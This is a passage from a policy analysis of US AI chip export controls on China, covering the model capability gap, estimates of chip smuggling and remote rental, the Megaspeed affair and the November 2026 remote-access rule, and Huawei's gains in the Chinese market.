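Other measurements give a gap of months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that in April 2026 American testers put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, found that on hacking alone, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. That gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The paper warns that these results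 don't predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

All these gaps appeared while the controls were in force, and nobody knows how large they would have been without them. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls the controls "a major contributor" to the American lead but does not estimate how much they contributed. Such an estimate matters to any argument based on the general lead, because if money, talent or distillation explains most of the gap, selling more chips would change it less than either side supposes.

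### From better models to injured people

Hacking is the military use with the best public evidence, and it needs few chips. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of the 32-step network attack cost AISI about $85 with two of Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten thousand runs with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460,000, which a state could easily afford. Refusing to sell chips can limit how capable a Chinese agency's hacking models become, but it won't stop the agency from running the models it already has.

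A Chinese state-sponsored group attacked roughly thirty organisations with AI in 2025, though it used an American model (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. The Kimi K3 results suggest that the American lead still matters for the next stage, in which a model reliably builds its own attacks on well-maintained software.

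Other weapons depend even less on a country's stock of AI chips. Physicists designed the first hydrogen bombs with computers much weaker than a modern phone, and a drone can recognise a target with one small processor. Sullivan said in 2022 that sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into its military equipment. This shows that sanctions can make weapons more expensive and less reliable, but also that an army can keep fighting with chips made for household appliances.

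Amodei doesn't believe the controls were ever designed to keep China from getting "a few tens of thousands of chips", because a trade of that size is easy to hide. This concession is a bigger problem for the narrow military version of the case, since a weapons laboratory could do a great deal with ten thousand. So a ban on sales to a whole country has to be about uses that need hundreds of thousands or millions of chips, more than designing one missile requires.

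Nvidia objects that nearly all its Chinese customers are civilian. It told The Wire China that commercial chips are no more of a threat than "commercial jetliners and consumer pickup trucks", whose export the US does not control. Alperovitch replies that Chinese law can compel any company in the country to cooperate with the armed forces and intelligence services. Sullivan made much the same point about military-civil fusion in *Foreign Affairs* as BIS does.

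These replies show only that a company could be made to help, not that it will, and they would apply equally to laptops and lorries. The general-lead version, which claims that sales will improve the whole country's AI, has a better answer because it doesn't need anyone to move chips from civilian to military data centres. A trained model is easy to copy, so if a games company's revenue and chips produce an excellent model, the army can have the same model the next day. The civilian objection is therefore strong against the claim that a particular buyer is a military supplier, but weak against the general-lead version.

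Amodei writes that a country without powerful AI, or even three years behind, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The measured gap is a matter of months. To explain how a general lead that short could protect a country, he and Alperovitch both rely on AI that speeds up AI research. Alperovitch says that the first country to reach this point will gain "a compounding advantage that may never be closed". Amodei is more cautious and in January 2025 called such an advantage "at least the possibility".

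Suppose the follower is six months behind, and the leader's AI starts to do research that makes progress k times as fast. By the time the follower has equally good AI, the leader has made 6 × k months of progress at the old pace. That is three years if k is 6, which might happen, but only one year if k is 2. The follower could also fall further behind if it has too few chips to run its new AI researchers. This is the best reason to think that compute will matter more in future than the present small gap suggests.

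Even a large lead might not permit conquest, because China, the United States, Britain and France all have nuclear weapons. Amodei worries that powerful AI could find nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. He concedes that this may not be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to assume so. At this point the argument rests on precaution rather than evidence, and how persuasive it is depends mostly on how large H is.

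A smaller benefit, time to prepare, is easier to establish. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period when defenders can use the best models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. The gap is four to seven months, which isn't long for a hospital or a power company to update its software. Still, this benefit doesn't depend on AI transforming warfare, and it shrinks gradually as the gap narrows instead of vanishing below some threshold.

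Surveillance differs from hacking because it needs more computing as the number of people watched grows. Amodei imagines an AI that reads billions of conversations and finds "pockets of disloyalty" before they grow. A government doing this every day would need a huge number of chips, though perhaps not the best model. Of the harms on the list, surveillance most plausibly depends on how many chips a country has.

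The main victims of AI-enabled repression in China would be Chinese citizens, and an American lead does not protect them. Amodei himself observes that even if several powers were evenly matched, each could still repress its own people. A ban on the whole country also withholds chips from its hospitals and universities, although he said in his January 2025 essay that the aim was not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. It is simpler to argue that supplying the police bureau that runs the system of repression makes the seller complicit, because that argument doesn't depend on predicting the future of AI.

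### Does a lead slow the race or speed it up?

Critics often object that trying to stay ahead makes everyone hurry. One observer quoted by The Wire China called the October 2022 controls "an act of war", and a government that sees them this way will probably invest more in AI and take less care. Supporters answer that China was already racing. It adopted a national AI development plan in 2017, five years before the controls. Supporters also think a close race is the most dangerous kind. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, Amodei argued that if the two countries were level, nothing would hold either of them back.

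A simple model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Two teams race to build a powerful AI. Each picks a level of caution, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI turns out to be safe, but caution slows the team down. Let L be the leader's advantage in ability, and h the hostility between the teams. At h = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at h = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If each team knows how able the other is, the most caution the leader can afford before the follower is tempted to cut corners and overtake is:

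s = L / h

In this formula, L reflects Amodei's argument that a larger lead lets the leader be more careful, and h reflects the race objection. Suppose L is 0.2 and h is 0.4, so that s is 0.5. If chip controls raise the lead to 0.3 but double the hostility to 0.8, s falls to 0.375, and a disaster becomes more likely despite the bigger lead. Nobody has measured L or h for the United States and China, so the model can't settle the argument. But it suggests that a government that wants its lead to improve safety should work as hard to limit hostility as it does to extend the lead. Sullivan seems to agree. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he summed up the Biden policy as "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition".

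The model also leaves out competition among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which a lead over China does not slow. Unless some rule makes these companies use that lead for safety work, they may well use it to develop AI faster. Amodei recognises this and wants a common legal framework for companies in democracies. In June 2026 he proposed one for the US that would require outside testing of the most powerful models and let the government block their release.

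Even under such a rule, every month the leader spends on testing shortens its lead by a month, so a six-month lead can't both keep American forces well ahead and allow six months of extra testing. Amodei wants democracies to slow down slightly but still go fast enough to "comfortably beat" the autocracies. That seemed easier when he was writing about a lead of several years in chip production than it does with models a few months apart.

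If the aim is safety, a different control might work better. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a treaty loosely modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States could import the most advanced chips only if they regulated their leading AI developers and an international agency had certified the rules. In principle, China could qualify. Access to chips would then reward caution, which a permanent ban on one country can't do. Belfield says the scheme would be much less attractive if AI progress stopped depending on compute.

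### Resilience instead of denial

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, object to the whole strategy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they class export controls on AI hardware as a form of nonproliferation, a policy that tries to limit how many people can get a powerful capability. They think such policies are hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and costs keep falling. They also think these policies make a society brittle, because people who count on keeping a dangerous technology from their enemies have less reason to prepare for them getting it. They would put the effort into resilience instead, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do.

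This fits the evidence on hacking quite well. If Chinese models reach the present American level within months anyway, everyone will need better defences whether or not chips are sold to China. Patching also protects against criminals and other states, whereas refusing to sell to China targets only China.

Two replies have some force. The first is that a gap between the best models and the rest gives defenders time to prepare, so refusal and resilience can work together. Amodei adds that good defences against powerful AI will themselves require comparably powerful AI, but this supports giving defenders plenty of chips more than it supports restricting the other side's supply. The second reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor expressly left military AI out of their analysis. A country can patch its hospitals' software, but it's much less clear what, besides weapons, would make it resilient to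 a better-armed opponent. Making a country more resilient also doesn't protect dissidents from their own government.

### Which version carries its burden

Refusing to sell to weapons programmes and to agencies that carry out repression has the best support. It assumes only that officials can identify these buyers with reasonable confidence, and the argument that a sale would make the seller complicit holds even if the buyer gets its chips elsewhere. But this justifies only a list of forbidden customers and uses. A presumption against every Chinese company also assumes that the listed buyers will routinely obtain chips bought by other companies. Chinese law could compel such transfers, but that is weak evidence that they happen.

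A country-wide limit on advanced chips has to rest mainly on the general lead. The modest argument is that refusing to sell keeps Chinese models some months further behind in dangerous skills such as hacking, and that defenders use those months. The July 2026 tests are evidence that the gap exists. The argument also assumes that chips cause a good part of the gap, which is likely but unmeasured, and that Chinese developers can't make up the shortage from other sources. The ambitious argument, in which losing the lead could mean losing a war, depends on all of this and on AI speeding up AI research several times over while the gap lasts. Given the stakes, someone who gives that even a one in ten chance could reasonably support the limit. The argument that the limit buys time for safety also requires American developers to slow down, and it is so far the least well supported of the four.

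## Whether refused chips reach China anyway

A country-wide limit on AI chips helps only if it leaves Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise have had. Many refused chips have reached China anyway, and Chinese companies rent many more in other countries. In the rule for weighing refusal, this leakage lowers e, the share of the harm that refusal averts. The size of the reduction depends on how much compute leaks and how much China would have bought if sales had been unrestricted, and nobody knows either figure well.

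### Diversion and remote access

Diversion starts with a lawful sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the supply chain: Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many pass through server makers, then a few big distributors and a loose network of small resellers. Somewhere along the chain, usually in a third country, an owner sends the chips on to China without a licence. Trading the chips is legal in China, so the last stage is fairly open, and journalists have found dealers and asked about their stock.

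With remote access, a Chinese company rents chips that stay in another country, such as Malaysia. Until November 2026 this was generally legal if the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not plan a forbidden use. BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network is not in itself an export. Rented chips are therefore a leak only if they undercut the purpose of the controls, and some do not. For example, a Chinese app company with millions of users in Indonesia might want servers nearby even if US rules let it buy the same chips for use in China.

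### Estimates from court cases and dealers

Researchers add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one because it has the same speed, though it has more memory. A B200 counts as a little over two.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of the compute in China. Epoch AI used two methods to estimate the total.

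One method was to list every smuggling case that prosecutors or journalists had alleged, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some allegations may be false, and some chips may never have arrived, but most smuggling probably never comes to light. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter does, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total depends heavily on that guess. Suppose half the alleged chips, 141,000, reached China. If they are a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total is 564,000. It rises to 1.4 million if they are a tenth and falls to 176,000 if they are four fifths. Epoch AI's full simulation produces almost the same range, from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

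The other approach multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Both inputs are uncertain. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The result was a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an upper limit of 2.3 million.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist had used the same dealer method for the think tank CNAS, and estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024 (range 20,000 to 800,000). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended their figure through 2025 to get 452,000 H100-equivalents (range 194,000 to 1.3 million). The three results agree quite well but are not independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for half of its own.

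These estimates also rest on few cases. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 until American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Super Micro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Adding that case raised the median to 312,000.

Counts based only on shipping documents are far lower. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth $13.4 million in total, and says this almost certainly understates the true volume. A single seizure in June 2026 was worth nearly as much as those 50 shipments combined. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 AI servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026).

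### Estimates from trade records

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Its public evidence is that China's customs records put the value of servers arriving from Taiwan at 75 times what Taiwan's records show leaving for China.

A large gap between the two governments' figures could exist without any smuggling, because they count different things. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country that made it. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which nobody restricts. If a Taiwanese factory sells a thousand of these to a distributor in Malaysia, and the distributor lawfully resells them in Shanghai, Taiwan records no exports to China and China records a thousand Taiwanese servers.

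The price per unit is better evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculated that the servers routed through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each. That is about what a machine with eight recent AI chips costs, and many times the price of an ordinary server. The average rose steeply in 2026 and passed the average for servers going to the United States.

Prices still can't show whether an exporter had a licence. Nanos and colleagues believe re-export from the United States is the largest source, and by August 2026 some of the servers arriving in China held licensed H200s. Average prices also depend on what customs officers count as one unit.

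The step from these records to 1.5 gigawatts is hard to check. The public statistics account for at least $11 billion of hardware in 2026, which would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. A new eight-chip server draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so together they would draw a little under 0.4 gigawatts, or perhaps 0.5 with cooling. The remaining gigawatt must come from hardware shipped in earlier years or from shipments recorded only in the private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip, including its share of the server and the cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s. That is in the upper half of Epoch AI's range, but the 1.5-gigawatt estimate covers almost another year of smuggling.

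*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, covers only one route. It reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some of the difference could be servers that Malaysia listed as bound for Hong Kong or Singapore.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range | Main evidence |
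|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 | Dealers in China |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million | CNAS figure, extended |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million | Alleged cases and dealers |
| Juniewicz | 2024–2025 | Over $3 billion, Malaysia only | None given | Customs records |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts | None given | Customs records and private data |

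Two broader counts offer a rough check on Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. The smuggling estimate would add about 3 percentage points, for a total of about 8%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a separate count from customs and production records, in which about 10% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in China. The two totals are close enough to suggest that the smuggling estimate is about the right size, although the 2-point gap between them is two thirds as large as the estimate.

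### How much refusal still keeps out

China probably gets more compute by renting it than by smuggling chips, but rented compute is even harder to estimate. ChinaTalk puts it at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It also counts 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-made chips and 460,000 of foreign chips bought legally, so smuggling and renting together supplied about half of China's total. Grunewald (2026) also puts their share at almost half in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

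The leaks should be compared with what China would have had without the controls. Comparing them with what it has makes the controls look about half effective. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China and a few other affected countries had consistently brought in 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. ChinaTalk cites a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. If China had bought 20% of these, it would have had 4 million. It legally bought about 0.46 million, so the controls blocked the legal sale of roughly 3.5 million. Smugglers supplied 0.66 million of these and foreign data centres another 1.03 million.

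| China's share of world sales if sales were free | Compute held back (million H100-equivalents) | Share replaced by smuggling | Share replaced by smuggling and renting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 43% | 110% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 19% | 48% |
| 25% | 4.5 | 15% | 37% |

In the top row, China ends up with more foreign compute than it would have bought, which is possible only if China would have rented some of that compute anyway. The lower rows are more plausible. According to licensing records that Congress released in November 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China in six months, which is more compute than ChinaTalk attributes to China in total. Buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need, but even an inflated figure of that size suggests a lot of unmet demand. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the January 2026 rule could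 allow up to a million chips into China, about four times as many as China could make itself that year.

Black-market prices also suggest that smugglers can't meet demand. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and lists one dealer who sold about $50 million worth for $103 million. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as anyone wanted, competition would reduce that margin until it only covered the cost and risk of smuggling. Like DeepSeek's founder, leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have complained of a shortage, as the Hudson Institute, another think tank, points out.

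If harm rises in step with compute, the 20% row makes e about 0.8 counting only smuggling and about 0.5 counting renting too. In the earlier example, where the harm is nine times the cost of refusal, refusal is worthwhile only if the sale is at least 14% likely to lead to the harm, or 21% if renting is counted. The range of estimates is much wider than those two figures. At the low ends of the Epoch AI and ChinaTalk ranges, leaks replace a quarter of the missing compute. At the high ends they replace 96%, and refusal would not be worthwhile at any probability.

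The result also depends on which harm the controls are meant to prevent. Even the lowest estimate of smuggling, Epoch AI's 290,000 H100-equivalents, is about ten times the "few tens of thousands of chips" that Amodei thought the controls could never stop. A state-backed weapons laboratory can presumably get the chips it needs, so e is close to zero for narrow military uses. It may be a half or more for preventing a general Chinese catch-up, which depends on the total number of chips.

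Chinese developers can also rent chips in foreign data centres, which lets them use the chips without bringing them into China. ChinaTalk doubts that this works for large-scale training, because sending data that far causes delays. A reader replied that China's limits on sending user data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle. If that is right, developers could still use foreign data centres to train a model on public text, but the centres would be of little use for domestic surveillance.

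### What Nvidia had to know about Megaspeed

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Between those dates, much of the argument about what chip sellers should know came to centre on one customer.

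Grunewald recounts that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers, which it rented to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. Renting them out was generally lawful, but some of the chips allegedly went to China. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. No court has ruled on what happened to the other roughly 50,000, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

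Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). In November 2026, Nvidia was still calling the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". Inspections are useful evidence, but inspectors can be fooled. The Super Micro indictment alleges that the defendants passed off non-working replicas as servers they had already sent to China.

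The Commerce and Justice Departments say they noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025 (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, and the Justice Department later took over a criminal investigation. Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations over server purchases since February 2025.

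Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped selling because Megaspeed did not seem to want Nvidia's staff to look at "some of the boxes" when they inspected its data centres (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public. He answered that his earlier statement "was not a lie", because he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

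In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says he believes that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. This could be true even if many chips were smuggled, since resellers could have diverted them later or Nvidia could have been wrong about its customers.

US law requires more than honest belief. Under BIS's regulations, a company has "knowledge" of a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, and officials can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoids the evidence. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia is not responsible for what a reseller does unless it knows that the reseller intends to divert the chips, but that warning signs create a duty to inquire, and an exporter may not "self-blind" by avoiding the answer. A customer who doesn't want anyone to look in the boxes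 is a warning sign, and by Huang's account Nvidia then did what the rules require. It remains unclear whether there were earlier signs, while the $4.6 billion of hardware was still arriving.

Jensen Huang has acknowledged an intimate relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, who is not related to him. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. China's embassy calls the allegations groundless smears, Singapore says its investigation of her had nothing to do with espionage, and Jensen Huang denies giving her confidential information. The relationship matters to the duty to know even if there was no espionage, because a company's judgement that a customer is honest is worth less if the company's chief executive is personally involved with the person who runs the customer.

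But the government had a duty here too. It had suspicions in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for records until May 2025. BIS could have ended the unlicensed sales at once by sending Nvidia an is-informed letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence to sell to a named customer. Investigators sometimes hold back to avoid alerting a suspect, but in this case waiting meant that Nvidia went on selling to a customer that officials already had reason to doubt.

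### The rule of 19 November 2026

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the new rule as the first policy response to the Megaspeed affair. The rule requires a licence for data centres abroad once Chinese-headquartered companies get a "significant" amount of compute there, directly or indirectly. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is 12,000,000 / 15,832 = 758 chips, or about 95 eight-chip servers. With the faster B200, it is about 333 chips. Either number of chips would be enough to run a small company's customer-service software, but training a leading model takes many thousands.

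BIS counts linked data centres as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer across several connected buildings. The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre that had only European customers later takes on enough Chinese ones, its owner or operator needs a licence, even one that wasn't a party to the original export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), provides for case-by-case review of these applications. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social media app shows its users, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they don't, they "face future export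 restrictions", so a foreign operator that ignores the deadline mainly risks losing its next delivery of chips.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS says it may punish other countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

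Suppose a Malaysian company orders 2,000 H200s. If the chips are for Kuala Lumpur, the seller now has to apply for a licence, and BIS decides whether to grant it. If they are for a new site in Spain, the destination alone does not require a licence, but the seller must find out whether Chinese tenants will use more than 758 of the chips. Before November, the seller usually only had to check that the buyer was not Chinese-owned or blacklisted and did not plan a forbidden use. Now the seller has to ask about the buyer's customers, and the data centre has to look into who owns them.

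There is a good case for putting this burden on the data centre, because it signs the contracts, sends the bills and can see how many machines each tenant uses. Sellers can't find this out as easily, but they can refuse to deliver until the data centre answers. BIS lacks the contracts and the staff. Avellar and Grunewald describe it as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap.

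A seller loses money on every customer it finds reason to doubt, so a test based on what it knows rewards it for not finding out, unless officials enforce the duty to ask. Companies also lack access to secret intelligence. Huang says the US government never gave him a defensive briefing about Alice Huang, and a smaller seller would be even less likely to get one.

Sellers reacted to the rule by doing less business than it allows. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order, and some data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Licences were available in principle for all of this business. But when a mistake could lead to prosecution,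 a seller is safest refusing everyone, including honest buyers, and BIS never has to give a reason for the refusal.

Retaliation worked for Beijing against the affiliates rule, so it has some reason to try the same against this one.

The rule leaves out data centres in the United States. BIS controls exports, and no chip is exported when a Chinese company rents or even builds a data centre in Texas and uses it from Shanghai. Nanos and colleagues note that this is still legal. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would close the gap by letting BIS control remote access as well as chip shipments. The 2026 defence bill contains a similar requirement. BIS could then regulate rentals directly instead of threatening the supply of hardware, though someone would still have to identify the tenant.

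### Do the leaks discredit the controls?

Supporters can fairly say that nobody has yet tried to stop the largest source of compute, renting, so it isn't evidence that controls fail. Renting was legal for four years, and by ChinaTalk's figures it supplied more than twice as much compute as smuggling.

Two alleged schemes, Super Micro's and Megaspeed's, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases. If most smuggling goes through a few very large buyers, a modest number of investigators could stop much of it. But investigators and journalists are most likely to notice big schemes, so these schemes probably make up a smaller share of all smuggling than of the list.

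Opponents make a good point that a policy should be judged by the enforcement it actually gets. By Epoch AI's central estimates, smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, while the US was tightening its rules. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because the ban on the H20 gave legal buyers a reason to turn to smugglers. Each new restriction also raises the black-market price, which makes evading the rules more profitable. Huang now says that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asks for a partnership with the government. Little such partnership existed while most of these chips were being smuggled.

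Both sides could accept the same accounting. Anyone who assumes a higher e because better enforcement would achieve it should add the cost of that enforcement to C, including the legitimate sales that nervous companies turn down. Inspectors cost relatively little, since the whole budget requested for BIS is less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. Lost sales in five countries may be much more expensive.

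The November rule should provide some evidence within a year or so. If poor enforcement was the problem, Chinese companies should rent less compute abroad, without an equal rise in smuggling. If smuggling rises enough to make up the difference, the opponents are right that Chinese buyers will get around the controls. Licensed H200 sales could make the result harder to interpret, since buyers who can get chips legally have less need of smugglers. Epoch AI noticed something similar in July 2025, when the US let the H20 back into China and black-market demand seemed to drop.

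## Whether refusing to sell strengthens Chinese chipmakers

A Chinese company that can't buy, smuggle or rent Nvidia's chips may order from Huawei instead. Opponents of the controls argue that these orders make Huawei a much better chipmaker, and that China eventually has more compute than it would if American companies could sell freely. If they are right, e is negative in the rule for weighing refusal, so refusal fails the test.

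### How refusal could backfire

If Alibaba could choose freely, it would probably buy Nvidia's AI chips over Huawei's, because they are faster and run on CUDA, the programming platform its engineers already know. If export controls leave it with Huawei's, its money helps fund Huawei's next design. Its engineers also have to adapt their programs to CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, and they report the faults they find, which makes things easier for the next customer. Nvidia loses the sale, the fault reports and, in the long run, the developers. Epoch AI thinks that much of Nvidia's software advantage came from such feedback from leading AI companies, and that Chinese developers could now give it to Huawei.

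Jensen Huang has argued for years that Nvidia should be allowed to compete in China. He told a podcast in April 2026 that conceding that market is "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). David Sacks argued more broadly that most of the world should run on American chips and models. By his argument, a sale that goes to Huawei is a small setback wherever the customer is.

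The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that the American market alone is too small to fund American chipmakers' research. It also argues that the controls give Chinese firms both a reason and an opportunity to replace American suppliers. ITIF would still restrict the machines that make chips because, it says, it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish".

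In a 2024 article in *American Affairs*, Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, described how the controls pushed Chinese chip factories, which used to prefer foreign machines, into working with domestic toolmakers. If he is right, withholding chipmaking machines also helps China learn to make its own, which is a problem for ITIF's position as well as for supporters of the controls.

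### What Beijing wanted anyway

Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace American chips, and ITIF's own figures support this. The Chinese government set up a chip investment fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and another of 204 billion in 2019, years before the first AI chip controls. A third, of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), followed in 2024. The government also wants China to make at least 70% of its own chips by the end of the decade.

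But the Chinese government's plan did not guarantee customers for Chinese chips. AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) quotes an interview in which Huang says that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. Chinese companies evidently kept buying American chips despite eight years of official encouragement to do otherwise. Beijing could probably have forced them to stop, but only by harming its own companies. The US controls cut off those companies' access to the chips without Beijing having to do it.

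Beijing has since begun to restrict sales of American AI chips to China too. AP reports that by the time President Trump agreed to H200 sales, the Chinese government had switched to encouraging domestic chips. It also requires import licences for H200s.

Sacks said in December 2025 that China was turning the H200 down because it wanted independence in semiconductors. But at about the same time, Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Beijing's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. He argued that Chinese companies were so short of compute that any American chip would help.

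Later events fit neither reading well. Once the US had approved the H200, Beijing let some in, so it wasn't holding out for complete independence. But it let in far fewer than Washington had licensed. In its best quarter under the new licences, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. BIS had approved 879,000 by May. Beijing seems to want enough American chips to ease the shortage without taking customers from Huawei.

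This weakens the case for selling now, because if Beijing rations Nvidia's chips, Huawei keeps its guaranteed buyers even when the US permits every sale. Opponents of the controls can answer that Beijing only does this because Washington showed that it might cut China off at any time. That is plausible, and Washington's reversals on the H20 in 2025 gave China more reason to worry. An article on the Chinese technology site 快科技, *出口管制埋下伏笔！黄仁勋离职前英伟达已遭遇国产芯片冲击* (2026), says that Chinese customers used to choose the fastest chip and now prefer a supplier they can count on. But if the opponents are right, the mistake was to start refusing sales in 2022, and selling in 2026 would not necessarily undo it.

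### Nvidia's shrinking share

The same article gives Nvidia 55% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025 and Huawei 20.3%. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% and Huawei 28%, according to data from the market research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips to China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000.

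Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000, and Huawei's rose by only half as much. Other Chinese suppliers replaced some of Nvidia's lost sales, since nine of the eleven that IDC tracks increased their shipments. But if Huawei had had eager customers and spare capacity, it would presumably have taken more of those sales.

These shares count chips rather than compute, so an H200 counts the same as an H20 despite having more than six times the processing power. Huang's 95% is his own figure, and he may have measured the market differently from IDC. The cause of the fall is also unclear, because both governments were restricting Nvidia's sales while its Chinese competitors were improving.

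### What limits Chinese output

Huawei can use its guaranteed buyers to grow only if it can make more chips. Epoch AI estimates how many it can make by adding up every source of the high-bandwidth memory the chips need.

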